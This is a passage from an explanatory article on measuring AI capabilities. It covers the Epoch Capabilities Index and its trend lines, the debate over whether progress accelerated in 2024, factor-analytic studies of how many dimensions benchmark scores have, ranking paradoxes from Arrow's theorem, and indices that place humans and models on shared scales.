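Epoch AI drew separate trend lines for ordinary models and for *reasoning models*, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared in September 2024. Since then the frontier has gained about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The scores below come from Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, before it changed the fitting procedure.

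| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none (anchor) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Two later models have raised the record. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The September trend line would have reached about 168 by then, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174, so the new record is well above the line but at the upper edge of the expected range. The comparison is approximate because Epoch refits every model whenever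 it adds results. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, went from 161.1 in the September data to 162 in Lee's article.

Lee's figures also include a real case of the ambiguous ranking in the invented maths and computer-use example. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. On a version of the index that uses only maths benchmarks, Astra set a record of 170. On the software engineering version, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Epoch puts these specialised scores on the general scale, so a model that scores 170 on maths does as well on maths as would be expected of a model with a general score of 170. Astra's higher overall score would have misled a buyer who wanted a programming assistant.

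Even the overall order is often uncertain near the top. Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, though each score had an interval about six points wide. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, reports that GPT-4 led for about a year and that the lead then changed hands 17 times, with leaders lasting a median of about seven weeks. Such counts don't depend on the size of a point, but a small revision of the scores could add or remove a leader.

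Forecasters mostly use the index by extending its trend line. Epoch's September line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. Ho and colleagues tested this method by extending the trend as it stood in September 2024. The forecast fell slightly short of what models achieved over the next year. They had deliberately chosen a hard case, just as reasoning models were arriving, but future changes in method could make a forecast inaccurate in the same way.

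People also bet on the index with play money. In Manifold's market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders at one stage gave a 29% chance to a score between 170 and 175, and 38% to a score below 170. The market uses whatever scores Epoch reports at the end of the year, but if Epoch changes its scale and the scores no longer mean the same thing, whoever settles the market may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous.

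Other forecasters want a unit that is easier to picture, so they convert the index into the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. Steady growth on the index would then mean exponential growth in the time horizon, so Lewis calls the two graphs essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis.

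Laboratories can use the same method to watch for sudden changes in their own models. According to the notes page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic applied a version of it to a mix of internal and external benchmarks when assessing the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview.

### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

A rise from 6 to 14 points a year would mean that frontier progress more than doubled in speed when reasoning models arrived. Ho and colleagues found something similar in 2025, when they fitted two straight lines to the frontier and used a computer to locate the change in slope. The rate rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of 2 they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

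They also tested the procedure on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when progress was steady. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, and the 2024 result needed support from other evidence.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) looked for that support in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of maths benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the following months. It repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four ways, one of which kept a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster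 progress.

Three of the four measures showed an acceleration. The best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch doesn't claim to know the exact rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change.

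Lewis offers a different explanation for the same pattern. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and they mostly tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Ho and colleagues' list of benchmarks fits this description fairly well. Those from 2019 include WinoGrande, HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense, while those from 2024 and 2025 include FrontierMath and several programming tests. If the index measures a different mixture of skills at its upper end, which Lewis describes as a tilt in the axis, the newest models will seem to pull away partly because the tests have moved towards their strengths.

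Suppose, for illustration, that models always gain 10 points a year in reasoning and 4 in everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 7 points a year. If reasoning's weight later grows to nine-tenths, the index rises by 9.4 points a year, about a third faster, although neither skill is improving any faster. Doubling the rate requires a much larger shift in weight. For example, raising reasoning's weight from one-tenth to nine-tenths increases the index's growth from 4.6 to 9.4 points a year. With numbers like these, a shift toward reasoning could quite easily explain part of the change in 2024, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

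Benchmark slopes provide some evidence for Lewis's account. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty for extreme values. A small gain in capability therefore raises scores more on the newer tests. The equation is meant to correct for this, but it assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Models that took both old and new tests link the two, and many of these models scored near the top of the old tests, where the choice of curve matters most, as the step from 88% to 97% showed. If the shape can differ between benchmarks, the data determine only the order of the models.

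WeirdML, the one measure that shows no acceleration, fits Lewis's explanation too, since it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and no change of tests in the middle. Both sides can account for it, so it doesn't help to decide between them.

Lewis acknowledges that his evidence is weak. The slopes would also be steeper if the newer benchmarks really do separate models more sharply and the equation corrects for this properly. Or the older benchmarks may only look shallow because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them. He didn't refit the index on the older or newer benchmarks alone, because he expected the remaining data to be too sparse for a negative result to mean much.

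Epoch's other measures are less independent of the ECI than they seem. The maths index draws on FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of a competition for American school students, all of which also count towards the ECI. It does answer one version of Lewis's objection, because a shift from common sense to maths can't affect an index made only of maths. However, MATH Level 5 is the only one of these benchmarks from before 2024, and Lewis found that its slope was 30% to 40% lower than the others. METR's time horizon uses separate tasks, but Lewis argues that it similarly joins an easier set to a harder one. It also agreed only loosely with the ECI in an earlier comparison by Epoch AI, which found a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on the ECI and a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's measure.

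Epoch warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress may not have sped up elsewhere. Epoch and Lewis largely agree on this. The evidence supports the claim that scores on maths and programming tests began to rise faster in 2024, but it is much weaker for AI capability in general. A stronger test would give models from before and after 2024 the same large set of questions, with a stable mix of subjects and enough range of difficulty that neither group scores near 0% or 100%.

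## How many dimensions benchmark scores have

The Epoch index gives each model one capability number because its equation allows only one. Other researchers have tried to find out how many numbers per model are needed to describe the scores, starting from the correlations between benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank models in the same order, and 0 means that a model's rank on one is no help in predicting its rank on the other. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of the benchmarks it tracks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI's methods note swaps the last two figures, but either way the difference is small, and a model that does well at coding usually does well at maths.

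### Components and factors

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) turns many scores into a few weighted sums. The researcher first rescales every benchmark to have the same average and the same *variance*, a measure of how much scores differ between models. A computer then finds the weighted sum that varies most between models, given a limit on the overall size of the weights. This sum is the first component. The second component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on.

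A large first component mostly reflects the fact that benchmark scores rise together, because its size depends largely on the average correlation between benchmarks. If *p* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share of the total variance is (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*)/*p*. For twelve benchmarks, that share is about 8% if they are uncorrelated and about 81% if *r* is 0.79.

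*Factor analysis* starts from an assumption about where scores come from. Each score is the sum of a part that depends on one or more hidden variables, called factors, and a remainder peculiar to that benchmark. With one factor,

score = loading × factor + remainder.

A benchmark's *loading* measures how strongly it depends on the factor. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and nothing else links them, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Factor analysis looks for the loadings whose products match the observed correlations as closely as possible. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that the remainder, the part of a score the factor doesn't explain, can include the effects of quirks such as odd phrasing or an unusual answer format. PCA has no separate term for these effects, so they influence its estimates of capability.

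When every benchmark has a substantial positive loading on the same factor, researchers call that factor a general factor. It describes how the members of a population differ, and it need not correspond to any part inside them. Suppose someone rated every laptop sold since 2000 on storage, screen sharpness and battery life. Newer laptops are better on all three, so the ratings would have a strong general factor. But no part produces it, because different suppliers improved the disks, screens and batteries separately. Among laptops from one year at one price, the factor might disappear, because a maker who spends more on the screen has less to spend on the battery.

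The choice of AI models also affects how strongly benchmark scores correlate. Epoch AI notes that its data for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, a range wide enough to raise the correlations. Fiction.liveBench, another benchmark in the collection, covers only models released since December 2024, and the ranking of those models is more likely to differ between benchmarks.

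### One leaderboard, tested two ways

The most detailed study of the question is *One Capability or Many?*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford. It uses a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same harness. When Zhu copied the leaderboard on 6 July 2026, it listed 548 *configurations*, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Of these, 421 had scores on enough benchmarks to include, but the main results come from the 96 that had scores on all twelve.

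Eight of the benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The other four, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, imitate paid work. GDPval contains professional tasks and scores models by comparing their outputs in pairs. Terminal-Bench tests models on command-line tasks. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, a model deals with a simulated user and must leave a database in the correct state.

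The first component's 79.4% share of the variance is close to the 81% in the example above because the average correlation between the benchmarks was also 0.79. If each benchmark contributes one unit of variance, the first component accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units and the second for 0.91.

Random numbers produce some correlations by chance, so a component has to be larger than chance would produce. *Parallel analysis* sets the threshold by generating many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real data. A component counts only if it is larger than the matching component in 95% of the random tables. The thresholds were 1.79 for the first component and 1.57 for the second. By this rule, which Zhu had chosen in advance, the benchmarks have one dimension, and the economic benchmarks have no factor of their own.

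A model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Zhu then removed the linear trend with release date from each benchmark's scores and repeated the analysis with three factors. The leading factor's share of the variance explained by all three fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

That drop of 14.9 points just missed the 15-point threshold Zhu had set about an hour before copying the data, and Zhu reported it as a failed prediction. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. The part removed reflects real improvement in newer models. But a leaderboard that mixes old and new models ranks them partly by age, and a buyer choosing between two models from the same month needs to know about the differences that remain.

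Zhu also tested how well the scores predict one another by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. One method used a single number for each model, the average of its other scores. Another used three factors. To keep the answers from leaking into the predictions, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the hidden benchmark or the models whose scores were being predicted.

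On the economic benchmarks, the single average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 80.8%, which reduced the unexplained part by about a sixth. The improvement was so consistent that it probably wasn't due to chance. It was slightly larger on average for the eight other benchmarks, and it also appeared with two, four or five factors.

Parallel analysis found one dimension, yet several factors predicted scores better than one number did. Both results can be right because a factor can improve predictions while explaining much less variance than parallel analysis requires. The first component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, which left 2.47 for all the others. A second component would have needed more than 1.57 units, nearly two-thirds of the remainder, to pass the threshold.

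Suppose one model scores 70 on tool-use tests and 50 on knowledge tests, and another scores 50 and 70. Both average 60, so a forecast from the average gives them the same score on a new tool-use test. A forecast from both scores would put the first model ahead. If most models score about the same on both kinds of test, uneven models like these add little to the total variance, but using both scores still helps predict their results.

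The prediction result held for two methods that fit straight-line relationships, which also gave the most accurate predictions. With two methods based on decision trees, the single average did better, perhaps because 96 models are too few for them to use three inputs well. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so the gain may come partly from benchmarks that closely resemble each other. Hiding all four at once would have been a harder test.

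All four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor, but so did a test of factual knowledge that penalises invented answers, so the three factors did not divide neatly into academic and economic ability.

### Why studies find different numbers of dimensions

Burnell and colleagues did an early study of this kind in 2023, with 29 AI models and 27 tasks. Kearns reports that they kept three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few AI models.

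Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people taking cognitive tests. They had predicted four separate abilities, taken from a theory of human intelligence, but that structure did not give a usable result, and a single factor fitted poorly. They accepted a version with a general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

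Later studies also disagree with each other. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human when the benchmark was assembled. Parallel analysis of these scores indicated five factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its data came from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu's did, so the two results are not fully independent.

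In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham applied PCA to the data behind the Epoch index and found one large component and a second of borderline size. The first accounted for only about half the variance.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 1 general, 1 smaller |
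| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | not reported | 1 |
| *One Capability or Many?* | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 1 |

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Three of Ilić and Gignac's tests covered different kinds of knowledge but had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they measured almost the same thing. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such a narrow selection may have inflated the general factor. Burnham's data include tests involving video, a factory-building game and computer use, which probably helps to explain why the first component was smaller.

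The number of models also affects how many dimensions can be detected. With thousands of models, chance correlations nearly disappear, and the eigenvalue threshold in parallel analysis falls close to 1. Kearns could therefore detect smaller dimensions than anyone could with 96 models. But Zhu's second component had an eigenvalue below 1, so a larger sample alone would not have changed that count.

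Researchers also use different rules to count dimensions. A more lenient rule keeps every component that explains more variance than a single benchmark does. Maimon and colleagues, whom Zhu cites, used it with a second criterion and found eight dimensions in 44 benchmarks. On Zhu's data, a criterion that balances fit against complexity gave four factors, while parallel analysis gave one.

The percentages depend on the scale of the scores, as the rankings of systems A and B did in the opening example. Using ordinary scores, Kearns found that one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tests share. The factor's strength in each model was related to the model's number of parameters, the values a neural network learns in training, and Kearns suspected that the factor mostly measured size. When Kearns converted the scores to log-odds, with a correction for guessing, and added size to the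 analysis, the largest factor accounted for only 41%.

This result came from the change of scale rather than from size, because the largest factor's share was also 41% when Kearns converted the scores and left size out. Zhu at first read the thesis as showing that size explained the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion had the opposite effect and raised the leading factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. A statement that one factor accounts for three-quarters of the variance is therefore incomplete without the scale and whether the figure refers to all the variance or only the part that the tests share.

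Model size explains some of the pattern. Kearns used each model's number of parameters to predict its scores, then calculated the correlations between the prediction errors on different tests. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Some pairs of tests had slightly negative correlations, but models that did better than their size predicted on one test still tended to do so on others.

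### One ability, or many that developers improve together

Burnham's second component gives high scores to models that do well at *agentic* tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on its own, but badly at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham named the component "Claudiness" and noted that it matches Anthropic's public focus on agentic coding. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra later differed in the same way on Epoch's specialised indices.

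PCA makes the second component uncorrelated with the first, so the result looks like general capability plus a tilt towards one kind of work. But two overlapping abilities, one for agentic tasks and one for maths and vision, would describe the same scores equally well. Statisticians call this change *rotation*. It is like redrawing the grid on a map at a different angle, which changes the coordinates of places without moving them. The number of dimensions can therefore be fairly clear even when the right names for them are not.

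Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can raise only that ability, and raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities that each need their own work. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of them, much as laptop makers improved disks and screens at the same time.

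Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, overtook specialised programs at many language tasks at once.

High correlations between benchmarks don't show whether models have one general ability or many separate ones that improve together, since either would produce them. Adjusting for release date doesn't help much. A single ability would rise over time, so the adjustment would remove part of its effect on the scores. If there are many abilities, the scores would still be correlated after the adjustment, because a richer laboratory can afford to improve more of them than a poorer one in the same month.

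Burnham regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic invested in agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one kind of training improved everything. But they might buy this material even if it also helped with other tasks.

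Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has been trained on, then checking whether its scores follow general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the known examples a biased sample.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this test. They adapted three psychological tests of specific mental functions, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a grid of patterns. On the image version of the matrices, models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. This seems to favour the contingent explanation, but they tested only ten models, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Some models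 also misread the images, so a low score may reflect poor vision more than poor reasoning. The combined score on all three tests, however, correlated at 0.86 with the standard benchmarks.

A training experiment would separate the explanations more directly. Researchers could make several copies of one model, give each copy extra training in a different domain, and test every copy in every domain. If the deep explanation is right, a copy that improves at bookkeeping should also improve at geometry and map-reading, whereas if the contingent one is right, it should improve only at bookkeeping. The result would probably fall between the two, and the amount of improvement outside the trained domain would show how far each explanation applies. Leaderboards can't provide this evidence because laboratories train their models in many domains at once.

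Which case holds would affect what a forecast can cover. In the deep case, a rising index is evidence about work nobody has tested, while in the contingent case it is mainly evidence about the kinds of work developers are paying to improve. Burnham expects capabilities would still rise broadly in the contingent case, but only as long as growth and investment allow developers to keep working on all of them.

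### Ranking models when benchmarks give different orders

A leaderboard has to turn many scores into one ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied the same problem in elections, where voters' rankings of three or more candidates are combined into one overall ranking. In 1951 he published a proof that no rule for combining them can meet all three of the following conditions for every possible set of votes. If every voter prefers A to B, A must rank above B. The order of A and B must depend only on how voters rank those two. No single voter may determine the whole result.

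Zhang and Hardt applied this to AI in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. In an invented example of the difficulty, five benchmarks rank two models, A and B, and A comes first on three. Then someone adds a third model, C.

| Benchmarks | Order before C | Order after C |
|---|---|---|
| Three | A, B | A, B, C |
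| Two | B, A | B, C, A |

Suppose a model gets one point for every model it beats on each benchmark. With only models A and B, A leads by 3 points to 2. When model C is added, B has 7 points, A has 6 and C has 2. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C came first on no benchmark. Comparing models in pairs, by which one wins on more benchmarks, would keep A ahead of B here, but with some other sets of rankings that method produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

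Averaging the actual scores avoids this problem, because adding C does not change the averages of A and B. Arrow's theorem does not apply to these averages, since they use the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. But the averages depend on how many points on one benchmark count as equal to a point on another.

Many researchers make benchmarks comparable by dividing each one's scores by their spread, as PCA does, but the spread depends on which models are in the table. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on one benchmark and trails by 6 on another, and the spreads are 20 and 10. A's lead becomes 0.5 and B's becomes 0.6, so B ranks first. If adding several very weak models widens only the second spread, to 15, B's lead falls to 0.4 and A ranks first.

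Zhang and Hardt measured how changes that should be irrelevant affect the overall ranking in seven benchmark collections that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the rankings differed from task to task, the more the overall ranking shifted after such changes.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, but real benchmarks mostly rank models in similar orders, so an overall ranking need not be arbitrary. The difficulty arises mainly in ranking close rivals such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Adding tests of computer use to a leaderboard of maths tests will give a fuller picture of what the two models can do, but which one ranks first will depend more on how the leaderboard combines the scores.

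## Humans and machines on one scale

Forecasts of "human-level AI" assume that people and AI models can be measured on the same scale. People differ from models far more than GPT-6 Astra differs from Claude Fable 5.1, so including them is a harder test of whether a single number works. On ARC-AGI, the abstract visual puzzles in the Epoch index, ordinary crowd workers average 77%, and graduates in science and engineering reach 98%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, people who have or are studying for a PhD in a different field score 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many AI models have instead done well on the science questions and badly on the puzzles.

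No pair of capability scores can reproduce both results, because in the Epoch index's equation, whoever has the higher capability also has the higher expected score on every benchmark. Giving the person the higher capability wrongly predicts that the person will win on science, and giving it to the model wrongly predicts that the model will win on the puzzles. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, met this problem when it added people to its own version of the index. To keep a single scale, it left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI. It could then rank people and models together, but only because it had removed many of the benchmarks on which people do best.

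### An index with four abilities

In September 2026, the lab published an index that gives every test-taker four abilities and keeps all the benchmarks. Nine human groups appear in it alongside the models. They include Average Human, Skilled Generalist (mostly educated people working outside their speciality), Domain Expert and Committee of Domain Experts. The expected score of a test-taker on a benchmark is

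g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

where θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The loadings a₁ to a₄ are positive numbers for how much the benchmark draws on each ability. The curve σ is the same S-shaped one that Epoch uses, and g is the score that guessing would earn, such as 0.25 on questions with four options.

A simplified case with two abilities and no guessing shows how this can fit both results. Suppose a person has an ability of 2 in puzzles and −2 in science, while a model has −1 in puzzles and 2 in science. Each subject has one benchmark, which has a difficulty of 0 and depends only on ability in that subject, with a loading of 1. The person then scores 88% on puzzles and 12% on science, while the model scores 27% and 88%.

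The abilities are added together inside the curve, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another on any benchmark that draws on both. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but couldn't get stable estimates from it.

The lab named each axis after the kind of benchmark that depends on it most purely.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
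|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above Average Human, below Domain Expert |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with Skilled Generalist |
| Legacy QA | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Below people, but untested |

The models' lead in science is less impressive than it looks. On WMDP Chemistry, a test of knowledge that could help someone make chemical weapons, people with PhDs in the field score 43% and the best model scores 81%. The lab thinks such tests mainly reward recall across a whole field, which is different from doing research. Humans lead on Legacy QA, a group of older question-answering tests, but the models they are compared with date from 2024 and earlier. No frontier model has been run on the eight tests that define the group most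 purely.

The date when AI reaches "human level" therefore depends on the capability measured and the humans used for comparison. If recent trends continued, the best models would reach the Domain Expert level on Fluid Intelligence by spring 2027 and match the highest-scoring individuals by mid-2028. On Agentic Capabilities, they would outperform a committee of experts by mid-2027. These estimates predate GPT-6 Astra.

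The lab also estimated how well each version of the index predicts benchmark scores left out of its data, by adding up the logarithm of the probability that the version gives to each of those scores. The total for four axes was about 1,000 units higher than for one, with a standard error of 33, and about 191 higher than for three. Each unit multiplies the combined probability by about 2.7, so the gain over one axis is very large, even spread over a whole table of scores. Some of that gain presumably comes from the puzzles, which a single axis can't fit once people are included.

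### How much the four axes depend on assumptions

Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, compared with about a fifth in Ho and colleagues' data. The index estimates four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. When the lab fitted the index without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes.

The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first is that a Domain Expert is at least as good as a Skilled Generalist on every ability, and a committee at least as good as its members. The lab needed this because experts had mostly taken hard tests and ordinary people easy ones. It may not always hold, since a real chemist may well be worse at visual puzzles than a designer. The second assumption nudges each new release in a family of models above the previous one, and by more if the gap between releases was longer.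 Some of the rise over time is therefore assumed, unlike in Ho and colleagues' index, although the data can outweigh this assumption.

Even with both assumptions, the ten runs produced two different sets of estimates. All ten found the same axes, but four placed people much lower on Agentic Capabilities and higher on Fluid Intelligence than the other six did. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average person on Fluid Intelligence. Both sets of estimates fit the scores equally well, so the data are not enough to determine whether models have passed the average person at this kind of puzzle.

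The human scores also rest on little data. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the score for Skilled Generalists is 40%, which comes from one computer science PhD student who doesn't especially like mathematics. The score for Domain Experts is 90%, from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Collecting more human scores would probably improve the index more than using a better statistical method.

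### When the same score means different things

Comparing two groups on a test requires *measurement invariance*, the condition that the test relates to ability in the same way in every group. Suppose two groups have the same arithmetic ability of 1, and both attempt the same word problem in English. The first group reads English fluently, and for them the problem has a difficulty of 0. The second group struggles with the wording, which raises the difficulty to 2.

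| Group | Arithmetic ability | Difficulty of the problem | Share who answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent readers | 1 | 0 | σ(1), about 73% |
| Less fluent readers | 1 | 2 | σ(−1), about 27% |

An examiner who assumed a difficulty of 0 for everyone would put the second group's arithmetic ability at −1, which is 2 units too low. Psychologists call this difference in difficulty between groups *differential item functioning*. They look for it by comparing people from the two groups who do equally well on the rest of the test. If the other questions used only numbers and symbols, both groups would get similar scores on them and the word problem would stand out.

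This check works only if most of the other questions are fair to both people and language models, and it is hard to know which ones are. A person may see a puzzle as a coloured grid while a model receives it as a list of numbers. A science question that is new to a person may closely resemble something in a model's training data. The four-axis index doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives each benchmark one difficulty and one set of loadings for both groups. If the format of a puzzle makes it harder for models, the index will record the effect as lower Fluid Intelligence.

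In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis suggests that one axis can summarise many of the differences between people because human brains are broadly alike, and that another can do the same for language models, which are also broadly alike. But the two axes correlate poorly. Lewis expects that IQ tests given to models, or AI benchmarks given to people, would still produce some common factor, but a much weaker one.

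He also warns against treating people as the standard of a balanced profile. He jokes that a bat scientist might find that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious biosonar. Similarly, when people call AI "jagged", meaning very good at some things and strangely bad at others, they are partly describing how it differs from the human profile, and a model designer might find people just as uneven.

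### Rating the tasks before testing the models

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), which first rates what each question requires and then finds how far each model can meet those requirements. *Nature* published a later version in April 2026.

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating records how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it may require level 4 in understanding minds but level 0 in reasoning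 about quantities.

The levels run from 0 to 5 and above. About one person in 10^(*l* − 1) should be able to meet a demand at level *l*, which means nearly everyone at level 1, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues derived this rule of thumb partly from education statistics, without giving the questions to large groups of people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated all 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample, and their ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's.

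A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that don't demand a higher level on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone added many copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3.

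Adding another model doesn't change the profile either, because ADeLe, unlike the Epoch index, uses only the results of the model it is measuring. The ADeLe Team argues that this also avoids a weakness of factor analysis, which can only find abilities that vary between the models in the data. If every model has an ability, or every model lacks it, no factor will appear for it.

The profile still depends on the choice of questions and scales. Zhou and colleagues included only benchmarks on which models of about GPT-4's level scored below 75%, so existing models did affect which questions they used. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge that every such list of abilities reflects the culture of the people who wrote it.

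The profiles of 15 language models differed in their relative strengths as well as their overall level. Larger models had more knowledge. Reasoning models, even small ones, did better at logic, quantities and questions about other people's minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last of these. A small reasoning model can therefore score higher than a large non-reasoning model on some scales and lower on others.

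### How well the ratings predict success

To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model on the demands of past questions and whether the model had answered them correctly. Each predictor then estimated its model's chance of success on other questions. They compared this method with a predictor that used a numerical summary of the words in each question, and with a language model that they trained to predict success from the full text.

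The table gives the average *AUROC* of each method, weighted towards the stronger models. AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

| Questions | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
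| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

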